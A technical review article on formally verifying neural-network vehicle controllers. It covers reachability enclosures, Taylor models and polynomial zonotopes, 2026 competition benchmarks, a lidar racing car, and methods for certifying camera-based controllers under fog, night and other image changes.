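The states a car could be in after a given time form its reachable set. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute an enclosure, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, explain why the enclosures stay sound over many steps. If the enclosure at one step contains every state the car could be in, the next one does too, because it covers every state the car could reach from anywhere in the previous enclosure. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the result is "unknown", because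 the car may never reach the unsafe states in it.

### Why overestimates grow

Suppose the invented steering network *u* = 1 − ReLU(*x* + 1) + 3·ReLU(*x* − 0.6) drives an invented car in a lane with kerbs 1.2 m to either side of the centre. Each command moves the car sideways by half of *u*, so the next offset is *x* + 0.5*u*. For starting offsets between 0.2 and 0.6 m, *u* = −*x*, so the offset halves at every step and the car settles in the centre.

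A verifier that stores only a range for *x* and a range for *u* gets a very different result. In the first step, *x* lies in [0.2, 0.6] and *u* in [−0.6, −0.2], so the next offset appears to lie in [−0.1, 0.5]. The upper end combines *x* = 0.6 with *u* = −0.2, although the network outputs −0.2 only at *x* = 0.2. The next step starts from the wider range and makes the same mistake again:

| Control step | True range of offsets (m) | Range from intervals (m) |
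|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.35 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.03 to 0.08 | −0.63 to 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.01 to 0.04 | −0.93 to 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.01 to 0.02 | −1.23 to 1.50 |

After five steps the car is within 2 cm of the centre, but the computed range extends past both kerbs, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bounds on *u* were exact at every step, and the error comes entirely from the fact that the calculation does not track how *u* depends on *x*.

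The remedy is to substitute the formula *u* = −*x* before computing any range. The next offset is then 0.5*x*, and the offset after five steps is *x*/32, which is exact. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the terms concrete reachability for computing one range at a time and symbolic reachability for analysing several steps as one problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the network and the equations of motion as one computation, so linear bounds like CROWN's can pass through both.

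But the formula gets longer with every step. A 100-neuron controller that runs 50 times amounts to a network of 5,000 neurons, with a copy of the equations of motion for each run. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the description of an exact reachable set grows with the total number of unstable ReLU neurons across all steps. Most tools therefore keep some of the dependence and simplify the rest.

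Updating the steering more often usually improves driving, but it makes safety harder to prove because each added step can introduce error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) cites results in which raising the update frequency reduced the area of states that a verifier could prove safe.

### Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes and splitting

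A Taylor model represents each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For example, a car with speed *v* and heading *θ* moves sideways at *v* sin *θ*. The polynomial *θ* − *θ*³/6 approximates sin *θ* with an error of at most |*θ*|⁵/120. For headings within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of straight ahead, the error is below 0.000003. For headings within 1 radian, it can reach 0.008, about 3,000 times as much for a range five times as wide. Because the error grows so quickly with the range, a narrow set of states tends to stay narrow, but a wide one can grow uncontrollably.

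Adding Taylor terms improves the approximation of the sine, but not always that of the smooth activation functions that some networks use instead of the ReLU. The Taylor series of the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), around *z* = 0 converges only for *z* between about −3.14 and 3.14. Outside that interval, extra terms make the approximation worse. Xie and Alanwar replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function over a whole interval instead of around one point. In their example, which uses polynomials of degree 10 for the function 1/(1 + 25*x*²) between −1 and 1, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the function's true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. With Chebyshev polynomials, they also obtained proofs on some closed-loop problems where the result had been "unknown".

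Polynomial zonotopes can represent curved sets. Cars that leave one point at the same speed with different headings end up on an arc. Any convex set that contains the arc, such as a box, also contains the area between the arc and the straight line joining its ends, where there are no cars. A polynomial zonotope can leave this area out because it describes points by a polynomial in a few coefficients between −1 and 1, which lets it bend. For example, with one coefficient *a*, the points (1 − 0.125*a*², 0.5*a*) closely follow an arc of radius 1 with headings within half a radian of the x-axis.

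*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) passes such sets through a network by replacing each activation function with a quadratic and adding the approximation error. For a ReLU whose sum *z* runs from −0.4 to 0.4, like the unstable neuron in the steering network, the formula gives 0.625(*z* + 0.4)². This curve is never below the ReLU and at most 0.1 above it, whereas two parallel lines enclosing the same ReLU must be 0.2 apart. The polynomial gets longer at each layer, so the tool regularly merges small terms, which makes the set slightly larger.

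If the enclosure still grows too fast, the verifier can split the starting set, as in branch and bound, and analyse the pieces in parallel. But dividing the range of each of four starting quantities into ten intervals already gives 10,000 pieces.

### The cruise-control benchmark

Four tools tried the adaptive cruise control benchmark in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report. As before, the controlled car must stay at least 10 + 1.4*v* metres behind a braking lead car for five seconds, where *v* is its own speed. Both cars start with zero acceleration, and the lead car then receives a command of −2 m/s². Each car's acceleration *a* follows its command *c* with a delay, according to

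d*a*/d*t* = −2*a* + 2*c* − 0.0001*v*²,

where *v* is that car's own speed and the last term is air drag.

All four tools proved the property for the whole starting set: immrax in 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach in 0.49, CROWN-Reach in 2.92 and CORA in 3.18. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the motion, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with ordinary, flat-sided zonotopes. The fastest tool, immrax, solved a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of every tenth of a second. This assumption can change the result. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the controller correct, while immrax found a violation under continuous updates.

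The proof covers every combination of starting values, but the scenario is not demanding. In the worst case, the cars start 79 m apart, and the lead car slows to about 23 m/s over the five seconds. If the following car held 30.2 m/s, it would still be about 67 m behind at the end, and the specification requires only about 52 m. To violate the specification, the network would have to accelerate the car at almost 1 m/s² throughout. The result therefore rules out a serious malfunction when the lead car brakes gently, but it is little evidence of how the controller handles an emergency stop.

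### Other vehicles in the 2026 competition

The remaining vehicle benchmarks were harder. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues report no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.5 s |
| Car driving to a target | 8 s | 11 s | – | 7 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
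| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2 s | 22 s | 33 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

In the second benchmark, a simple car model must reach a small target area within ten seconds, starting from a square 5 cm wide. Simulated cars reach the target only at the last moment, so even a small overestimate of where the car could be can make the proof fail. JuliaReach split the starting set into 21 pieces.

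The robot benchmark compares two networks of the same size, one with standard training and one with robust training, which adjusts the weights to sets of states instead of single states. The robustly trained network was much easier to verify. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it and 640 for the other. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how sharply it reacts to its inputs as well as on its size.

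Spacecraft docking remained unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed enclosure of the possible states grew explosively. JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of starting velocities. Another hard problem was balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. Only CORA proved the property for this problem, with each starting range cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the starting set's volume.

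Three tools found counterexamples for an aeroplane model. CORA first looks for a violation in random simulations, then repeats the violating run with reachability analysis because rounding errors could produce a false violation in simulation. None of the networks in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs.

### A racing car with lidar

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested whether such a proof carries over to a physical car. They used a small racing car that steers by lidar, which measures distances with laser rays. Ten times a second, the network received these distances and output a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way, while the throttle stayed constant. The car started anywhere in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of a hallway and drove for seven seconds through a right-angled turn. The specification required it never to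 come within 0.3 m of a wall.

The verifier needed a formula for the sensor's readings, which can be written for a hallway with straight walls. If a wall is a distance *d* away and a ray leaves at an angle *α* from the shortest line to it, the sensor measures *d*/cos *α* along that ray. For a wall 1 m away, turning the car one degree changes a ray at 0 degrees by less than a millimetre, but it lengthens a ray at 75 degrees by about 27 cm. Near the corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow both cases.

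Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks, each with 21 sensor rays as input and two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Their tool, Verisig, verified ten of them after splitting the starting range into pieces 0.2 or 0.5 cm wide. An average piece took one to six hours, with only about a tenth of that time spent analyzing the network and the rest spent on the car's motion and the sensor. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 pieces for one network, but it failed with 61 rays, far fewer than the actual sensor's 1,081.

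The team then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve networks, in a hallway of the same dimensions. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, but only 72 were safe with the surfaces uncovered. A ray that bounces off a shiny surface doesn't return, so the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. The proofs were still correct, but they assumed that every ray returns. For rays that did return, the sensor model was good, with more than 90% within 5 cm of its prediction. When the researchers removed five random rays near the turn in simulation, similar crashes appeared. They could not train a network that tolerated the missing rays.

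In the covered hallway, the ten verified networks drove safely in 90 of 100 runs, and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. These counts support a weaker claim than Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving in that hallway. In the uncovered hallway, one verified network crashed in every run, while an unverified one drove safely in eight of ten. The training algorithm made more difference. In the same hallway, networks trained with TD3 drove safely in 50 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for those trained with DDPG.

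Another limit of that proof is that it covers only seven seconds of driving. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) extended the proof to tracks of any length, though only in simulation. They built tracks from five kinds of segment, a straight and four turns. For each kind, they proved that a car entering within a certain region leaves within another region without crashing. Each exit region lies inside the next segment's entry region, so the proofs combine to cover any sequence of segments. The entry region they computed was only 8 cm wide and covered about a third of a degree of heading. Even so, they had to split it into 1,000 pieces for each turn, and each piece took an average of 6 to 12 hours to verify.

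### Working backwards from a crash

Forward analysis checks whether a chosen starting set is safe. To map the failure region, a program can start from the crash and work backwards to the states that lead to it. In the steering example, offsets above 0.6 m give *u* = 2*x* − 1.8, so the next offset is 2*x* − 0.9. The car hits the right-hand kerb at 1.2 m in one step if 2*x* − 0.9 ≥ 1.2, which means *x* ≥ 1.05. A car starting at 0.975 m or more hits it within two steps, and one starting at 0.9375 m or more hits it within three. With more steps, the boundary approaches 0.9 m, and every car that starts to the right of 0.9 m eventually hits the kerb.

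Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this for general equations of motion. Let *l*(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The value *V*(*x*) is the smallest *l* that the car will encounter within the time limit if it starts at *x*. With discrete time steps, the program sets *V* = *l* at first and then repeats

*V*(*x*) ← min{ *l*(*x*), *V*(next state after *x*) }

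once per step. The states with *V* ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, which is the closed-loop failure region. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version of this rule.

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) applied the method to controllers that use camera images. The method needs the equations of motion, a definition of the unsafe states and a simulator that can render what the camera would see from any state. The network can be any size, because the program only runs it and doesn't have to bound its output. The first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with three state variables: distance from the centreline, distance along the runway and heading. The researchers rendered an image at each of 101 × 101 × 101 grid points, ran the network once on each image and computed *V* on the grid.

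The map showed an unexpectedly large failure region at one place on the runway. The network had mistaken a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. When the researchers painted over the marking in the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same start. It also stayed on the runway at night, when the marking was hard to see. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find this failure once. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67 days, because each run needs many images.

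Computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The analysis of an indoor robot with five variables required 24 million grid points and took 6.5 days, six of them spent rendering images and running the network. Another moving vehicle would add at least four variables for its position, heading and speed. With 21 values for each, the number of grid points would grow by a factor of 194,481, and the six days of rendering and running the network would become about 3,200 years.

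In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) therefore trained a second neural network to approximate *V* from about a million sampled states. This let them add time of day and cloud cover as variables. The computation took about 15 hours, compared with 19 hours for a grid. They expect a larger advantage with more variables.

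Neither version is a proof, because a grid can miss a failure between its points and a trained approximation of *V* can be wrong. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues obtain a sound map for a similar taxiing task by dividing the states into cells. For each cell, they bound the network's commands and record every cell the aircraft could enter next. They then follow these links backwards from the edge of the runway to mark every cell that might lead off it, which also marks some safe cells where the bounds are too loose. The guarantee holds for images from a learned model that stands in for the camera.

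## Can verification handle camera images?

A verifier can only cover a set of inputs that someone has described exactly. For the cruise-control network, that description is a few number ranges. For a camera, nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixel values could appear on a given road. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They note that verifying it on camera images would have required them to define every image that looks like a runway.

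Much of the work on verifying image networks starts from one photo and lets every pixel change by up to a small amount ε. The resulting set of images is called a ball. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the ball covers faint sensor noise but not fog or night, which change many pixels far more. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that even a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel.

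A larger ε does not help. Suppose a lane line has brightness 0.9 and the asphalt 0.2. If the line moves sideways by its own width, every pixel it leaves or enters changes by 0.7. A ball with ε = 0.7 contains the image with the shifted line, but also a plain grey image with no line and images with a line in any other place. No network could steer acceptably on all of these, so the verifier would report failures that no car will encounter.

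### Blending clear images with fog, night and low sun

In their September 2026 study of two simulated roads, Ghalan and colleagues let one number vary instead of thousands of pixels. At each of many positions along the road, the driving simulator CARLA rendered two images from exactly the same camera position, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or under a low sun. The set to verify consists of all blends of the two:

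*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_condition − *x*_clear), with *s* between 0 and 1.

A pixel with brightness 0.2 in clear weather and 0.6 in fog has brightness 0.4 at *s* = 0.5. Because every pixel depends on the same *s*, the verifier can bound the steering output as a function of a single variable. The researchers used CROWN and split the range of *s* into 16 pieces at each position. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted value. Optimising the slopes, as α-CROWN does, took far longer but tightened the bounds very little.

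Each road has two networks, one trained on clear images only and one trained on all four conditions. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons. The arterial road networks have 50,944 and 101,888 because they needed larger images to drive that road successfully. The networks only steer, while a conventional controller holds the speed at 8.94 m/s (20 mph).

### From a steering error to a lane departure

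To turn the bound on steering into a verdict on the whole drive, the researchers start from the 0.668 m of room on either side of a centred car. If a steering error Δ*δ* persists, the car keeps turning, and its sideways drift after *T* seconds is approximately

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δ*δ* / (2*L*),

where *v* is the speed and *L* = 3.005 m is the distance between the axles. Setting *y* to 0.668 m gives the largest error the car can absorb:

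*δ*_tol = 2*L* × 0.668 / (*v*²*T*²*δ*_max) = 0.0120.

Here *δ*_max is 70 degrees, the steering angle that corresponds to a network output of 1, so the tolerance is about 0.84 degrees.

The time *T* represents how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the highway drives, using the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and got 1.85 seconds. The highway results therefore partly reflect the fit, although they stay the same when *T* varies over a 1.7-fold range. The arterial road is the fairer test because they used the same value there without refitting it.

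About every 14 m along the road, the verifier bounds how far the condition can move the network's steering output from its output on the clear image. The criterion compares the average of these bounds with the tolerance, so a brief error to the left can cancel a brief error to the right. An earlier version used the single worst image and rejected networks that drove without trouble.

Each position may have its own value of *s*, so the worst possible average deviation is the average of the worst deviations at the individual positions. Testing every combination of ten values of *s* at the arterial road's 133 positions would take 10¹³³ drives. The bound covers all of these combinations, as well as the values between the ten, and takes a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

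### Ten agreements out of twelve

The study has 16 cases, but the four in clear weather tell nothing, because a clear image cannot deviate from itself. These are the other twelve:

| Road | Training images | Condition | Largest drift in simulated driving | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | fog | 0.40 m | yes |
| Highway | clear only | night | left lane | no |
| Highway | clear only | low sun | left lane | no |
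| Highway | all four | fog | 0.11 m | yes |
| Highway | all four | night | 0.26 m | yes |
| Highway | all four | low sun | 0.16 m | yes |
| Arterial | clear only | fog | left lane | no |
| Arterial | clear only | night | left lane | no |
| Arterial | clear only | low sun | left lane | no |
| Arterial | all four | fog | 0.59 m | no |
| Arterial | all four | night | 0.30 m | no |
| Arterial | all four | low sun | 0.67 m | yes |

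The verifier's verdict matches the outcome of the drive in ten cases. The two exceptions are the fog and night cases for the arterial network trained on all four conditions. Specific patterns of strengths, with one value per position, push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so no sound verifier could have certified either case, however tight its bounds.

These patterns require the fog to thicken and thin from one position to the next so that it always pushes the steering to the same side. The simulator never renders such fog, and a real road is unlikely to have it. Still, the refusal in fog may be a useful warning. Sixteen more networks trained on all four conditions drove 83 laps of the arterial road under a stricter limit, and none passed.

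The last row of the table is a weak success. The verifier certified the network under low sun, but the car drifted 0.67 m, which equals the lane budget at the reported precision. The certificate limits only how much low sun changes the steering, and this car drifted 0.40 m even in clear weather.

### Did the study find failures between the test cases?

Ghalan and colleagues conclude that, for the arterial network trained only on clear images, "the failure was between the test cases the whole time". Under low sun, the network's average steering error was within the tolerance at full strength but 1.87 times the tolerance at *s* = 0.60. In fog, it was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.01 times at *s* = 0.41.

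The drives do not support this conclusion. The car left its lane at full strength in both conditions, and nobody drove it at *s* = 0.41 or 0.60. An ordinary test drive therefore finds both failures, while the calculation for the same conditions misses them. A large error at an intermediate strength cannot explain why a car leaves its lane at full strength. The highway network trained on clear images seems to be a third case. Its car left the lane under a uniform low sun, although its average error exceeded the tolerance only when the strength varied along the road.

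The averaging is a likely cause, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose fog shifts the steering left by three times the tolerance in one bend and right by the same amount in the next. The average error is zero, but the car may leave its lane before it reaches the second bend. The calculation also uses images from fixed positions on the route, and once a car starts to drift, its camera captures different ones.

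The failures at intermediate strengths are therefore predictions, which the researchers plan to test. The fog prediction is sensitive to the fitted value of *T*. The tolerance depends on the square of *T*, so fitting 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85 would put the error of 1.01 within the tolerance. The low-sun prediction would hold unless *T* were below about 1.35 seconds.

A test would also have to account for the difference between a blend and an image of milder weather. Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance, so if full fog leaves 4% of a distant car's contrast, fog half as dense leaves 20%, the square root of 0.04. The blend at *s* = 0.5 leaves 52%, which makes the car much too visible. At night the simulated car has its headlights on, so the halfway blend shows a headlight beam on a road in daylight.

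The researchers tried a physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area of the image. They abandoned it because the network's steering reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They also left out rain, because the simulator renders it with a random element that two fixed images can't capture.

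### Computing the images from geometry

If the shape of the scene is known exactly, a program can calculate how the image changes as the vehicle moves. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues do this for scenes made of coloured triangles. Each corner of a triangle falls into one pixel of the image. As long as every corner stays in its pixel when the camera moves, the image and the network's output stay the same. The program can therefore run the network once for a whole region of camera positions.

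The regions are small. With the 1,920-pixel-wide camera in the paper's worked example, a corner 10 m away moves to another pixel after less than 4 mm of sideways movement. The method could prove safety or find collisions for a simulated drone in scenes of around 100 triangles. The proof assumes that the world looks exactly like those triangles, and that the drone is a single point that always faces the same way and keeps moving forward.

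Estornell and colleagues compute bounds on pixel values instead of looking for identical images. They start from DeepG, a method that handles transformations such as rotation. To rotate an image, a program finds where each new pixel lies in the old image and interpolates between the neighbouring pixels there. For a range of angles, DeepG computes two linear functions of the angle for each pixel, one never above the pixel's true value and one never below it. Because the bounds for all pixels depend on the same angle, they preserve a connection between pixels that is lost when each pixel can vary independently.

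DeepG rotates or shifts the whole image at once. Estornell and colleagues instead divide the image into objects, bound each object under its own movement, and layer the results into a complete image. They then pass these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. This gave them sound reachable sets several steps ahead for three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images for one step took 17 seconds for the cart and 26 seconds for a two-link arm.

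The method assumes that the scene consists of known objects and that the state determines how each one moves in the image. Both assumptions hold for a drawing of a cart and a pole. But on a street, buildings and cars show new sides as the camera passes, and rotating or shifting a flat picture can't reproduce that.

A more realistic option is to reconstruct the scene from photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes made of Gaussian splats, soft-edged coloured blobs fitted to photos of a real place. It computes lower and upper limits on each pixel's colour over a continuous range of camera positions and angles, in scenes of up to 750,000 blobs.

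The blobs' order from front to back can change as the camera moves. If the program merges all possible orders, several differently coloured blobs can count as frontmost at once, and the upper limit may turn white. The method therefore bounds each blob's contribution separately, by checking which blob in each pair is in front. The limits are guaranteed only for the reconstructed scene, so they don't cover a parked lorry or snow that wasn't there when the photos were taken.

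### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. Their GAN generates a runway image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent variables. The latent variables are free numbers that cover other differences between images, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Feeding the generated image into the controller makes one network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle much like a network that takes measurements.

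The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and traced the links between them, as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues later did for a similar task. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves the runway. They also proved that if the heading is within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

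Both results hold only for images that the generator can produce. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list the simplifications that made the analysis possible. The images shrank from 200 by 360 pixels in colour (216,000 numbers) to 8 by 16 in greyscale (128 numbers), and a smaller network replaced the original GAN. Katz and colleagues also cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. This was sensible, but it means that the set of images covered by the proof depends partly on which ones looked right to the researchers.

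The generator was checked by searching for the closest image it could produce to each training image. This can reveal when a generator leaves out part of its training data. For example, one rejected version drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes. But the training images all came from a flight simulator and a 200 m stretch of one runway. Chakraborty and Bansal found that a taxiing network mistook a side marking for the centreline. A proof that relies on this generator would miss that failure if the marking lay outside the 200 m stretch.

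### Regions of a learned latent space

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) presents SEVIN, a method for steering networks. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each 80-by-64-pixel greyscale image into a code of eight numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. SEVIN does not represent the car's position or heading.

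The next step is to collect the codes of all images that belong to one range of steering commands, such as 0.1 to 0.4, and draw a convex shape around them. The verifier α,β-CROWN then treats the decoder and the controller as one network and checks whether every code inside the shape leads to a steering command in that range. The two simplest of the five specifications require only that the command has the correct sign.

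Two controllers met all five specifications on unaltered images. When the brightness varied by up to 20% either way, the smaller one, NvidiaNet, violated the specification for commands from 0.1 to 0.4. The larger one, ResNet18, met all five until the variation reached 50%, when it violated two. Most checks took less than a second, compared with three to five seconds for brightness checks that gave the verifier a range for each pixel.

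The proofs cover images produced by the decoder. To apply them to camera images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that compressing and rebuilding an image barely changes the steering command, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. The difference can be measured on recorded images, but those measurements do not establish how large it is on other images.

The way the images are sorted into groups is a bigger concern. The paper describes the steering labels as commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but its formula for the groups uses the output of the controller under test. If the researchers used the formula, an image of a left bend on which the controller steers right goes into the "right" group. A proof that everything in this group leads to steering right would then count the mistake as correct behaviour. Labels from the autopilot would avoid this. With either label, the proofs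 cover only single commands, so they do not show that a car stays on the road.

### World models

The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of values corresponds to, for example, an ordinary afternoon. Two recent studies try to solve this with world models, which are networks trained to generate what a camera or other sensor would observe. World models often predict the next image from earlier ones, but in these studies they only generate the image for a given state, and known equations of motion supply the next state.

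*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables altogether, so each state has exactly one image. On four simulated tasks, this made the computed ranges for how well the system meets its specification 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. In one task, the specification requires a car to brake behind a stopped car without hitting it and end up no more than 3.5 m behind it.

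When starting distance, starting speed and two braking constants could all vary, 55.55% of the starting set was still undecided after 800 seconds of computing. The image part caused most of the overestimate, averaging between 67% and 78% depending on the task. The method also assumes that a car at a given distance and speed always sees the same image, so it doesn't account for changes in lighting.

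Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, bring variation back in a form that has a physical meaning. Their September 2026 model has one latent variable, the height of the sun, which runs from 0 to 90 degrees. A result can therefore cover every height of the sun instead of every value of some unnamed number. The task is to stop before a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells:

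| Stand-in for the camera | Study | Safe cells | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the last row. Working backwards from the collision decided most of the safe cells for both stand-ins.

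The controller fails on about a third of the starting states, and in nearly all of these no controller could avoid a collision. Full braking decelerates this car at only 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. Applying the same calculation to the whole grid shows that a collision is unavoidable from about 32% of all starting states. Better steering or braking software could therefore remove only a thin strip along the edge of the failure region. This strip would be much easier to see if the specification excluded the starting states where a collision is unavoidable.

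To get the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the benchmark's distance-estimation network with a convolutional one, because verifiers still handle the original type poorly. The result also depends on the world model, which includes the sun but not clouds, rain or dirt on the lens. The researchers state that no formal guarantee connects this model to the camera.

### How well must a stand-in match the camera?

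Researchers usually judge a learned stand-in by how closely its images resemble real or simulated ones. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, report better pixel accuracy and structural similarity than earlier GANs. But two of the studies suggest that resemblance is a poor guide to how the controller will behave. In the steering study, the fog formula matched the images fairly well but still had the wrong effect on the steering.

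The other is Geng and colleagues' comparison of two versions of their world model. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the version trained only to match the images had a slightly smaller image error, but the controller's commands were off by 0.248 on average. Training the model to match the controller's commands too reduced the average command error to 0.018. Giving the commands too much weight in training made the images much less accurate and barely improved the commands. A model tuned to one controller may also be wrong for the controller that replaces it.

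Results from a simulator do not always carry over to a real track. Habeeb and colleagues cite experiments by Fremont and others in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of the unsafe ones were unsafe there. About one in 15 runs that were safe in simulation was therefore unsafe on the track. These were individual test runs, but a proof about a simulated camera would not close this gap either. Geng and colleagues suggest measuring how far the real and simulated cars diverge and putting a statistical bound on the difference. The guarantee for the real car would then hold with a certain probability, like the result of a road test, but it could cover far more starting states.

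## How large a network can be verified, and what sets the limit?

The driving networks in these proofs are much smaller than current driving models, as the table shows. It includes VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier that the yearly VNN-COMP competition uses to test how far verifiers scale, and Alpamayo 1, an open vision-language-action driving model that NVIDIA released in January 2026.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Weights | Inputs that a proof covers |
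|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-control benchmark | 100 | under 2,000 | all starting states of a five-second braking scenario |
| Steering networks for the two simulated roads | 5,152 to 101,888 | – | blends of a clear image with fog, night or low sun |
| PilotNet-class network that they imitate | about 107,000 | about 250,000 in the original PilotNet | none |
| VGG-16 | about 13.6 million | 138 million | small pixel changes to single photos |
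| Alpamayo 1 | – | about 10 billion | none |

VGG-16's place in the table suggests that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The number of unstable neurons, which can be on for some inputs in the set and off for others, matters more, as do the number of layers and the functions used besides ReLU.

### Unstable neurons and the number of cases

Deciding whether any input to a ReLU network violates a specification is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

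*Reluplex* gave a proof of this in 2017, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The original proof relied on guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, without showing that the counterexample could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is on or off. Once these states are fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a standard method quickly finds a matching input or shows that none exists. The difficulty is therefore all in choosing the states. With *k* unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so each additional unstable neuron can double the work. If *k* stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

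To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle includes the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

gives 0 if *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 1 in every other case. A network can add up one such term per condition, with extra neurons to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. The total reaches the number of conditions only if some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle fast. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for this.

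Worst cases aren't necessarily typical, though. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from puzzles like these, with up to 100 variables and so up to 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all of them.

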